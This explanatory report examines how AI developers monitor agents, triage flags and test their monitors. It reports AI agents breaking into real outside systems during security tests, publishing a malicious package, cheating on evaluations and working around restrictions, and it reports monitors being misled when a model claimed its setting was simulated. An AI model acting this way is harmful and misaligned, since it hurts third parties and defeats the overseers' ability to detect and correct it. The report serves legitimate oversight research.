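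The third delay also combines two stages, containment and repair, that can take very different amounts of time. Pistillo and colleagues define it as the time from review to mitigation, and in their example it ended when OpenAI stopped the run. But stopping a run doesn't repair whatever allowed the agent to misbehave. A company could report a delay of 2.5 hours and leave the same weakness open for a month, so reporting containment and repair separately would be more informative.

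The second delay alone is much longer in Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring. Few transcripts reach a person, but the company reports that people almost always review those within a week of their creation, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Reviewers can still discover a recurring problem in a model's behavior after a week, but that is far too late to interrupt an agent.

### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

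All three delays apply only when a monitor flags the problem. When Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, the break-ins went unnoticed for much longer. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because someone had misconfigured the test machines.

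Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest of which took place in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on Thursday 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified the affected organisations on Monday. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

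The fourth incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair for the period before July. Anthropic looked for incidents without a complaint from any victim, but only after bad news from another company. It also says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts.

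Better software would not have solved everything, because triage can fail even when detection works. Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure, but nobody escalated it.

The Next Web describes another incident at Anthropic. Contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a company's models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

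| Incident | How the company found out | Delay before that | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent | Its own monitor | Up to 15 minutes | Run stopped about 2.5 hours later |
| Anthropic, API key | Outside tip | Several weeks | Contained within 90 minutes |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | Search after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Organisations notified three days later |
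| Anthropic, fourth test incident | Staff assembling records for METR | About seven months | Affected party notified |

In the Anthropic incidents, nearly all the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, so faster reviewers would have made almost no difference. Even a mediocre monitor on the right traffic could have shortened the delay by months. The test runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a response as fast as OpenAI's might have cut the attacks short.

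It would still have been too slow for the incident in which a Claude model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so that it was available. PyPI's security system then removed it automatically, months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

### Stopping an agent without a person

OpenAI also monitors agents that outside developers build with its models. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these developers, the monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact and can block the rest of the conversation. This automatic stop works only if the developer's software preserves the conversation in one of three ways that let OpenAI recognise when it continues. Otherwise, the developer can receive an alert, but the agent carries on. This monitoring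 doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces, although other safety checks still apply to it.

A stop leaves the developer with quite a lot to do. Some of the agent's actions may already have taken effect, and the stop doesn't reverse them. The developer has to:

- prevent the application from carrying out further actions or automatically retrying the task;
- save the tool calls and other records;
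- have the person responsible for the task compare what the agent did with what they wanted;
- review any changes the agent has already made.

The alert contains little information. It has an identification number, which the developer can use to look up a category of concern, and sometimes not even that. It never includes a transcript. One field indicates whether OpenAI paused the request, but "true" means only that OpenAI registered the block, so someone still has to check that the agent stopped. There is also no general way to resume a stopped conversation, which makes false alarms disruptive for long tasks.

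A narrower option is to block individual actions and let the agent continue, but a persistent agent can then try something else. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up. The company concludes that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user never wanted.

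Anthropic ran the records from three of the four test incidents through auto mode and part of its after-the-fact monitoring to see what these existing monitors would have done.

| Model involved | Actions auto mode would have blocked | After-the-fact monitor |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed it; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
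| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The percentages in the middle column don't measure the chance of stopping the attack. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point of a block, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. In ordinary use, repeated blocks like these would have passed control to the user, who would probably have noticed the attack. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a block. Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, possibly because the session looked like a normal security exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

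The after-the-fact monitor missed Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The reasoning hindered detection in this case, although it led to the detection of the internal research model.

The real-time classifier that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably catches these attacks. But Anthropic designed it with these incidents in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new kind of incident. Anthropic also scanned transcripts of its own recent tests. It reports that models had used various misconfigurations without compromising any outside system, and that it found no case of a model escaping its own sandbox. It now runs an extra classifier on internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents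 of this type, alongside wider after-the-fact monitoring.

### Searching old records

When a company discovers a gap in its monitoring, it can have an AI model read its saved transcripts. This is probably the part of incident response where automation saves the most reading. Anthropic needed about a day to search 141,006 test runs and identify three incidents. If each run took ten minutes to read, the same search would have taken people about 23,500 hours.

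Reviewing the contractor traffic that had run without biological-risk filters was a far larger job, covering about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
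|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate tests of the model's safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts, which would take 15 to 61 hours at 10 to 40 minutes each. They found a few conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Someone also had to write the criteria, work out where each transcript came from and decide which groups to leave mostly unread.

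That last decision is open to question. According to Anthropic, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors as a red-teamer, whose work is to try to get dangerous answers out of a model. That person's conversations would have been counted among the deliberate tests, and staff read only 30 of those 378. If none of the 30 was concerning, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that no more than about 34 of the 378 were, which is a weak guarantee when a single successful attempt could matter a great deal.

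The scan could also have missed problems before anyone sorted the flags. It covered what people wrote, so it might have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer, or a person who split a dangerous project into small questions over many conversations. The model had instructions to look for biological content, so the results provide no evidence about other kinds of misuse in the same traffic.

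A scan that flags nothing is hard to interpret without knowing the model's detection rate. A model that catches 90% of dangerous conversations would almost certainly flag at least one if there were ten, but if there were only one, it would have a 10% chance of missing it. A company could estimate the detection rate by planting known examples in the old records before the scan.

A search can also miss incidents if it covers the wrong place, as Anthropic's first search for test incidents did when it missed the January case. Even a complete search can't undo the damage from an answer that a contractor read a year ago, though old records can help a company warn victims and prevent a repeat.

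### Five thousand flags at once

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a serious incident could overwhelm the people who review flags. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags, and people review about 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's reviewers do. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, during which the agents could continue to act and trigger more flags.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading because Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews are what remains of about 100,000 flags after filtering. Another 5,000 raw flags would be a 5% increase and, at the usual rate of filtering, would add two or three reviews. The example works only if all 5,000 get through the filters. That could happen in a real emergency, since the filters should pass on real problems, but it is much rarer than 5,000 extra raw flags.

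A pace of 50 a week is also not the most that people could manage. Reading 50 transcripts takes 8 to 33 hours, less than one person's working week. At the same speed, the 5,000 flags would need between 833 and 3,333 hours:

| Full-time reviewers | Time to clear 5,000 flags |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21 to 83 weeks |
| 10 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| 150 | 1 to 3 working days |

The last row is plausible, since Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a security effort that began in April 2026. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt that it could keep pace with a severe incident this way. One reason for doubt is that product engineers don't know what a sabotaged training run looks like, and somebody would have to teach them during the crisis. Reviewers who work faster and longer also tend to miss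 more. Adding people helps most if the company has already trained them and given them access to the records.

Stopping the flow of new flags can matter more than adding reviewers. If there is a backlog of *B* flags, new ones arrive at λ a week and people clear μ a week, the backlog takes this long to clear:

$$T = \frac{B}{\mu-\lambda}$$

If an enlarged team clears 500 flags a week while the agents generate another 400, a backlog of 5,000 flags takes 50 weeks to clear. If the company pauses the agents, no new flags arrive and the same team finishes in ten weeks. To finish as quickly without a pause, the company would have to nearly double the team, to 900 reviews a week.

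Anthropic faced a slower version of this problem in the spring of 2026. Its automated checks flagged faulty training environments, people had to decide on each one, and the faults began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them. The company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair their own. It reinstated the flagged environments, more than 10% of the total, only after they were repaired. A company can therefore get through a backlog by halting the source and spreading the work, but Anthropic had a month to do this, and nobody would have that long with thousands of agents misbehaving at once.

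Reviewers don't necessarily need to read every flag before acting. If one faulty instruction caused most of the 5,000 flags, reading a few dozen may be enough to find it. If reviewers read 60 flags at random and all of them have the same cause, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the flags have another cause. That could still be as many as 250 flags, and a separate attack could be among them, so the unread flags need at least an automated check.

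Long delays may also push companies to let AI agents handle flags on their own, for example by ending jobs or withdrawing access. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report these cases separately from those that people review. Otherwise, average response times could fall sharply just because people were reviewing fewer flags.

### Diagnosis and repair

Companies are starting to use agents to investigate faults in ordinary software as well. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineering team that assigns a Claude agent, which it calls a "superfan", to each component of its system. Each agent checks its component's logs and performance data for anything strange, including subtle problems that conventional alarms would miss.

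Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype that monitors a system after a change, when faults are most likely. An agent reads the code and writes a plan of what to measure. Ordinary software carries out the plan, and a second agent investigates anything unusual and can escalate it to a person. Congdon found that this gives fewer false signals and uses much less computation than leaving everything to an agent.

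Agents can watch around the clock and follow several possible causes at once, and Congdon already starts a group of them when investigating an incident. Hugging Face also used its own AI when OpenAI's models attacked it. According to Scientific American, the company described this AI as integral to detecting and investigating the breach, which involved many thousands of separate actions.

None of these accounts includes a measured repair time. Congdon reports finding faults in unfamiliar systems faster and more precisely than was possible a year earlier, but gives no figures and adds that a person who knows a system well may still be faster. Faster diagnosis also shortens only part of the repair. If a fault takes an hour to fix and 40 minutes of that is diagnosis, an agent that halves the diagnosis time reduces the total by only a third. A fair test would randomly assign similar faults to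 teams with and without agents and measure the time until the service worked again. Comparing the faults that agents handled with those that people handled would probably make agents look better than they are, because people tend to keep the hard ones.

In the longer term, the people who run a system will also be less prepared to take over when agents fail. Congdon points out that as agents write more of the code, these people have read less of it.

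Investigating an AI model's behaviour is harder than finding a broken server, partly because the model's own explanation can be wrong. In July, Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be part of the exercise. It later withdrew this as too strong a claim to base on what the models had written. By then its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with small changes to the evidence. For Claude Opus 4.7, the results were:

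| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---:|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added a firm instruction from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. This suggests a simple fix, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the limits of each exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Software can run thousands of such experiments, but people had to think of the competing explanations and decide which details to change.

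The same repair might not work for other models. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers made the surroundings look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause for this, but thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training exercises that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Staff had compared versions trained with and without these exercises, and preferred the one without them because it was more usable. Fixing that kind of fault means training a model differently, which takes far longer than correcting a setting, and people have to decide how much usability to give up for it.

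### Reporting to victims and governments

Companies have little time to investigate an incident before the law requires them to report it. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. In the surge example, people reading a total of 50 transcripts a week would have read about 21 of the 5,000 flags by the New York deadline and 107 by the California one.

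Anthropic identified its three test incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on the Monday, when a 72-hour limit would have expired. Its lawyers would first have had to decide whether the incidents met the legal definition. A report filed that Monday would also have been incomplete, because nobody had yet found the fourth incident. Short deadlines are still useful because victims need to change their passwords before anyone can fully explain what happened, but companies will have to correct many early reports.

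The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. This creates an awkward incentive not to search records thoroughly, because a company that does will find more incidents that it must report by a deadline.

Automation helps most with reporting when cases are numerous and similar. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material or related exploitation to NCMEC, the US centre that collects them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* attributes 12,614 of these, or 84%, to hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. An unfamiliar incident with an AI agent has no known fingerprint to match, so a person has to work out what is important about it.

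AI can at least check the resulting report. Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The check took 24 minutes. The model criticised one section for being more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticised Anthropic for removing an important incident entirely when it could have published an anonymised version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it still published the report.

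## How are monitors tested?

Testers compare a monitor's flags with some other record of which transcripts contain a problem. False alarms are fairly easy to count, because people read flagged transcripts anyway and can note which ones are harmless. Misses are much harder to count, because nobody reads most of the transcripts that a monitor lets through. To find misses, testers can pay people to label transcripts, plant problems themselves, collect problems that staff noticed, or read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Each method finds different problems, so the same monitor can get very different results depending on the method.

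### Comparison with human labels

One way to test a monitor is to have people label a set of transcripts and check whether the monitor agrees with them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how to do this. The tester runs the monitor, picks transcripts from the results, has people label them and calculates the error rates. The selection has to include transcripts that the monitor did not flag, because otherwise the tester can't find any that it missed. Ideally, the labellers don't know the monitor's verdict or what result the researchers expect. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call failed, but a question of judgement, such as whether a reply was harmful, needs several people.

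Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a search for refusals, cases in which an AI agent declined to do a cybersecurity exercise. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. An LLM judge did far better, with an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled transcripts. Refusals are easy to recognise, so this score doesn't show how well a judge would detect sabotage. After reviewing the results, the team improved one of the definitions and compared the judge with the same labels again. A second score of this kind is likely to be too high because the new definition was written to fit those transcripts, so a fair retest needs new ones.

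Human labels can also be less solid than they look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 100 items, of which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree about 10. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. But each passes 90% of the items, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

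Kappa measures agreement between graders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the first grader's labels were the truth and the second grader were a monitor, the monitor would catch only 5 of the 10 failures, a detection rate of 50%. Some of a monitor's measured misses may therefore result from disagreement among people about what counts as a problem.

The choice of transcripts matters as much as the labels. In another example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 95% of items are routine, 3% are borderline and 2% are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so a single miss changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Stratified sampling, in this case taking 40 items of each kind, reduces that change to 2.5 points, but the sample no longer has the same mix as real traffic.

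Suppose a test sample contains 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, and only the defective ones are real problems. If a monitor flags 2 of the routine items, 10 of the borderline ones and 36 of the defective ones, 36 of its 48 flags are correct, a precision of 75%. In 1,000 ordinary items, most of them routine, the same rates would produce about 48 routine flags, 8 borderline ones and 18 defective ones, a precision of about 25%. A company that planned its review team around 75% precision would get about three times as many flags as it expected.

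Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a labelled set as an open question. They used a quarter of their data, but the number of real problems in the set matters most, and a quarter of a large data set might contain only two. Even with 50 problems, a monitor that catches 45 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 79% to 96%.

### What CAISI learned from test transcripts

CAISI built such a tool to search transcripts of its own AI tests for cheating, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Some agents had looked up the answers on the internet. Others had crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. Cheating produced a successful solution in 0.1% to 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the test and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

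CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a design in which three language models read each transcript along with the criteria for cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the task's intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10, and the software combines the ratings. CAISI's published results count cases with an average rating of at least 5.

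The main lessons are in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Occasional spot checks may not catch something as rare as cheating, so CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive criteria, such as flagging every internet search, and narrowed them after people had read the results. This order makes sense because a tester can see false alarms and remove them, while a monitor that starts out too strict leaves no trace of what it missed. CAISI also:

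- looked for cases where the models disagreed, and used them to find unclear criteria;
- told the models whether the agent had succeeded, which they had struggled to work out from the transcript;
- had them cite message numbers, so that people could check a finding quickly;
- kept the human labels to test later versions.

CAISI's tool also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote some of the agents' rules to make them clearer. In one test, the original rule forbade agents to look up any additional information about a software weakness, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. A company could probably reduce false alarms in the same way by telling its agents exactly what they may do.

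CAISI gives no figures for how much each change helped. One of the most useful aids, the intended solution, is rarely available outside a test, because a developer who already had the correct code would not need to ask an agent for it.

### Which measures predict workload?

Testers summarise their results in several ways, and a monitor can do well on one measure while burying its reviewers in false alarms.

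| Measure | What it measures | Does it predict workload? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate | Share of problems flagged when, say, 1% of harmless transcripts are flagged too | Yes, because the false alarm rate determines most of the flags |
| Area under the ROC curve | How well the monitor's scores separate problems from harmless activity, over all thresholds | No |
| Problems found per hour of review | Real problems found, divided by reviewers' hours | Yes, if the base rate and review times stay the same |
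| Delay | Time from an action to the flag, the review and the response | No, although a heavy workload lengthens it |
| Agreement between labellers | How often people give the same label, beyond chance | Only roughly, since disputed cases take longer |

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with a problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

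That average includes thresholds that produce too many false alarms for any company to use. For example, two monitors could each have an area of 0.9. The first scores 80% of problems above every harmless transcript and the other 20% at random, so it catches about 80% of problems at a 1% false alarm rate. The second scores every problem above 90% of harmless transcripts but below the remaining 10%, so it catches none at that rate. In real tests, monitors in *RSI Control* (2026) had areas of 0.88 to 0.94 but caught only 56% to 81% of attacks at a 2% false alarm rate.

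The number of problems found per hour of review is closer to what a manager wants to know. In the earlier worked example, reviewers found 90 problems in 841 hours without the second filter, about one every nine hours. With the filter, they found 81 in 23 hours, or 3.5 an hour. But a monitor can do well on this measure by flagging very little, so the detection rate needs to be reported too. If the monitor flagged only the ten most blatant problems, reviewers would find 12 an hour at five minutes each, and 90 problems would go unnoticed.

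Average delay has a similar flaw, because it includes only the problems that someone eventually found. Suppose a monitor flags nine problems within ten minutes and misses a tenth, which someone finds seven months later. The average delay is at most ten minutes until the tenth problem is found, and then rises to about three weeks. It would be safer to report the share of known problems found within an hour or a day, and to count the missed ones as not found.

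### Planted test cases

Testers who plant problems themselves know the right answers, so they can count how many the monitor misses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a simple version of this test. METR gave AI agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent that was pursuing something extra. Because METR controlled both the agent and the monitor, it could also vary the strength of each and see how that affected detection, which isn't possible with ordinary traffic.

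The test measures the detection rate on the planted cases, which may differ from the rate on real misbehaviour because the tester has to imagine what that will look like. The monitor will seem better than it is if the planted cases are too crude, and worse if they are much more devious than anything the agent would do. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that the measured miss rate depends on how the testers produce the cases.

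Accidents are particularly easy to leave out of a test set. Test cases built around malicious behavior would be unlikely to include an agent that causes harm while misdescribing its situation, as Mythos 5 did when it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Replaying real incidents avoids this problem, but there are few to replay, and a developer who has studied them will have built the monitor to catch them.

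Planted cases are more trustworthy for comparing versions of a monitor than for estimating its detection rate on real traffic. If a company changes its monitor and the detection rate on the same cases falls from 90% to 70%, something has probably gone wrong. The comparison could still mislead if the new version is worse at the planted kind of problem and better at others, so it helps to plant several kinds and report the results for each separately. Planted cases can't measure precision, because the tester decides how many problems to put in.

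### Comparison with problems staff reported

Employees sometimes notice misbehaviour on their own, and a company can check whether its monitor flagged the same transcripts. Because this misbehaviour is real, the test avoids the problem that planted cases may be unrealistic. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

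For example, suppose there are 100 real problems, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Its true detection rate is 60%. If employees report only 20 problems, all of them obvious, the monitor will have caught all 20, and checking it against their reports will give a detection rate of 100%.

The same weakness affects Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which found the four incidents the company already knew about. The check was sensible, and a failure would have been alarming, but people had already managed to find those incidents, so they may be easier to detect than ones nobody has found. Such comparisons are most useful when the monitor fails, because an incident that employees report and the monitor missed gives its developers a definite miss to study.

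### Random checks of unflagged transcripts

The remaining way to count misses is to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. If the sample is random, nobody has to guess what the problems look like, but the sample has to be very large.

The 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier shows how large. If a share *p* of unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

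$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If people check 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of a million and find no bad ones, up to about 0.1% (3/3,000) of the million could still be bad at 95% confidence, or 1,000 transcripts. If they find one bad transcript, that limit rises to about 0.16% (4.7/3,000).

The table applies the rule to a monitor that has caught 90 real problems and left a million transcripts unflagged. Reading each transcript takes ten minutes.

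| Transcripts checked, none bad | Problems that could remain | Lowest detection rate this allows | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 10,000 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 47% | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 90% | 50,000 hours |

After 500 hours of reading without finding anything, the company could say only that its monitor catches at least 8% of problems. The true figure might be 90%. In that case, the monitor would have missed about ten problems, and 3,000 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding any of them. Confirming a high detection rate for rare problems this way would take far more work than reviewing the flags.

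The table also assumes that people recognise every problem they read. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A company could spend much less by having a more capable model do the reading, but that model might miss the same problems as the monitor.

The rule also limits what a test can show about false alarms. A monitor that raises none on 1,000 harmless transcripts could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%. On a million transcripts, that would mean 3,000 false alarms, or 250 hours of review at five minutes each.

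Weighted sampling gets more out of the same reading time. The company checks more transcripts where it expects problems, and corrects for this afterwards. If π is the chance that a given transcript had of being picked, each bad one that turns up counts as 1/π transcripts:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{bad transcripts found}} \frac{1}{\pi}$$

Suppose that a monitor leaves a million transcripts unflagged, and 10,000 of them scored just below the threshold. People check a random 1,500 of those 10,000 and find 15 bad ones, then check a random 1,500 of the other 990,000 and find none. They checked 15% of the first group, so it contains an estimated 100 bad transcripts. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the full million would have included only about 30 from near the threshold, and would probably have found none of the bad ones.

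This is only a partial remedy because of the second group. Its upper limit is now 3/1,500 of 990,000, or 1,980 problems, twice the limit from the simple sample. Finding a single bad transcript there would add 660 to the estimate. Weighting works well for problems the monitor nearly caught but badly for those it confidently passed. To look for problems it confidently passed, a company could choose transcripts by something other than the monitor's score, such as whether the agent had access to important systems.

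### Testing the whole process

A monitor can pass all these tests and the company can still fail to notice a problem, because detection also depends on coverage, on the later filters and on the people who read what is left. The end-to-end detection rate combines them:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{share flagged} \times \text{share passed on} \times \text{share recognised}$$

If the shares were 90%, 80%, 60% and 90%, people would recognise only 39% of problems, even though the monitor catches 80% of the problems it reads.

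*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot work out this figure for Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's published figures leave out the later filters. In April, Anthropic corrected its own risk update to clarify that its attack tests had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. OpenAI's comparison with staff reports has no known set of problems to measure against. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its after-the-fact monitoring.

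GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of artificial attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the artificial attacks similar to the real ones they might face.

Multiplying the first three figures together would nearly give the end-to-end rate. The result is inexact because problems tend to cluster, so the share of traffic monitored can differ from the share of problems monitored. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. Yet the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the tests from which its models attacked Hugging Face, so multiplying by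 99.9% would have given a badly wrong rate in that case. GovAI's request for separate figures by type of deployment helps if the categories are narrow enough to expose such gaps.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing monitoring coverage, monitors and human reviewers together. A company would plant known flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all its agents' activity and count how many got past both the monitors and the reviewers. Flaws planted in unmonitored traffic would count as misses, so gaps in coverage would lower the score. No company has publicly tested its human reviewers in this way.

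Other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but withholds, alongside samples from real patients.

Planting ten flaws a week would add only modestly to the reading. If half of them reached people, Anthropic's reviewers would have five more transcripts a week on top of their usual 50, which would take one to three hours. Over a year, the 520 planted flaws would be enough to estimate the end-to-end rate to within about four percentage points. The flaws would have to differ, since 520 copies of one flaw would measure only how well the company catches that one.

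Planted flaws are harder to manage than the test images used at airports, which vanish when the test ends. A planted flaw that everyone misses could end up in working software, so someone has to keep track of every one and remove it in time. The people planting flaws also may not think to put them in the places that the monitoring misses. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

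### Outside assessment

A company that tests its own monitors also chooses the test cases and decides which results to publish. Outside evaluators can check both choices if they have enough access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

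Charnock and colleagues want to go further, with evaluators who work inside the company and have much the same access as its employees. For monitoring, these evaluators would examine three things:

| Subject | Question | What evaluators would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do monitors read the activity that matters, including sub-agents, tests and work on sensitive systems? | The live pipeline, the rules that assign traffic to stronger or weaker monitors, samples of transcripts |
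| Accuracy | Do monitors flag harmful behaviour, including behaviour an agent tries to hide? | The running monitors, samples of flags, the company's own test results |
| Escalation and review | Do flags reach the right people soon enough to prevent harm? | Queues, the filters that discard flags, records of past incidents |

Working inside the company helps evaluators most when they test coverage. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it missed sub-agents' calls entirely. An evaluator with only a copy of the monitor and a set of transcripts could not have discovered this, because the missing calls would not have been in the set. The exercise dealt with coverage and accuracy, but METR's account doesn't mention any test of escalation and review.

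Outside evaluators also face the volume of material that led companies to automate monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and handed much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the activity under investigation, and the evaluators could not question the model involved.

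Findings also go out of date because companies keep changing their monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the company could redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. That statement is important because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted in a later METR assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

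The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting evaluators of this kind. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as a way to reassure companies worried about their reputations. These clauses would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Companies would be most tempted to do so after a bad result, so the published assessments would make monitoring look better than it is.

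## How reliable are monitors?

A monitor's detection rate varies by type of problem and depends mostly on whether the problem leaves a trace in the material the monitor reads. Monitors catch most kinds of cheating that their developers already know about. They do much worse when an agent confidently reports success after failing, and one attack strategy got past Anthropic's monitors almost every time.

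### Errors hidden by a broken system

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied ordinary mistakes in business documents. They generated records for 120 fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, they also made a version with one inserted error, such as a wrong total, a wrong quantity or a date out of sequence. An AI system for auditing processed all 220 sets, and eight monitors checked the data it logged.

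The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern was the same whether or not the documents contained an error, so the findings were useless for locating the 100 errors. This happened because the auditing system treated every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents with each other never received any. One monitor flagged the resulting nonsense about 46 times per run, with or without an error.

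Most of the monitors were statistical. They compared a measurement *x* for one document with the average x̄ and standard deviation *s* for all the documents in the run:

$$z = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

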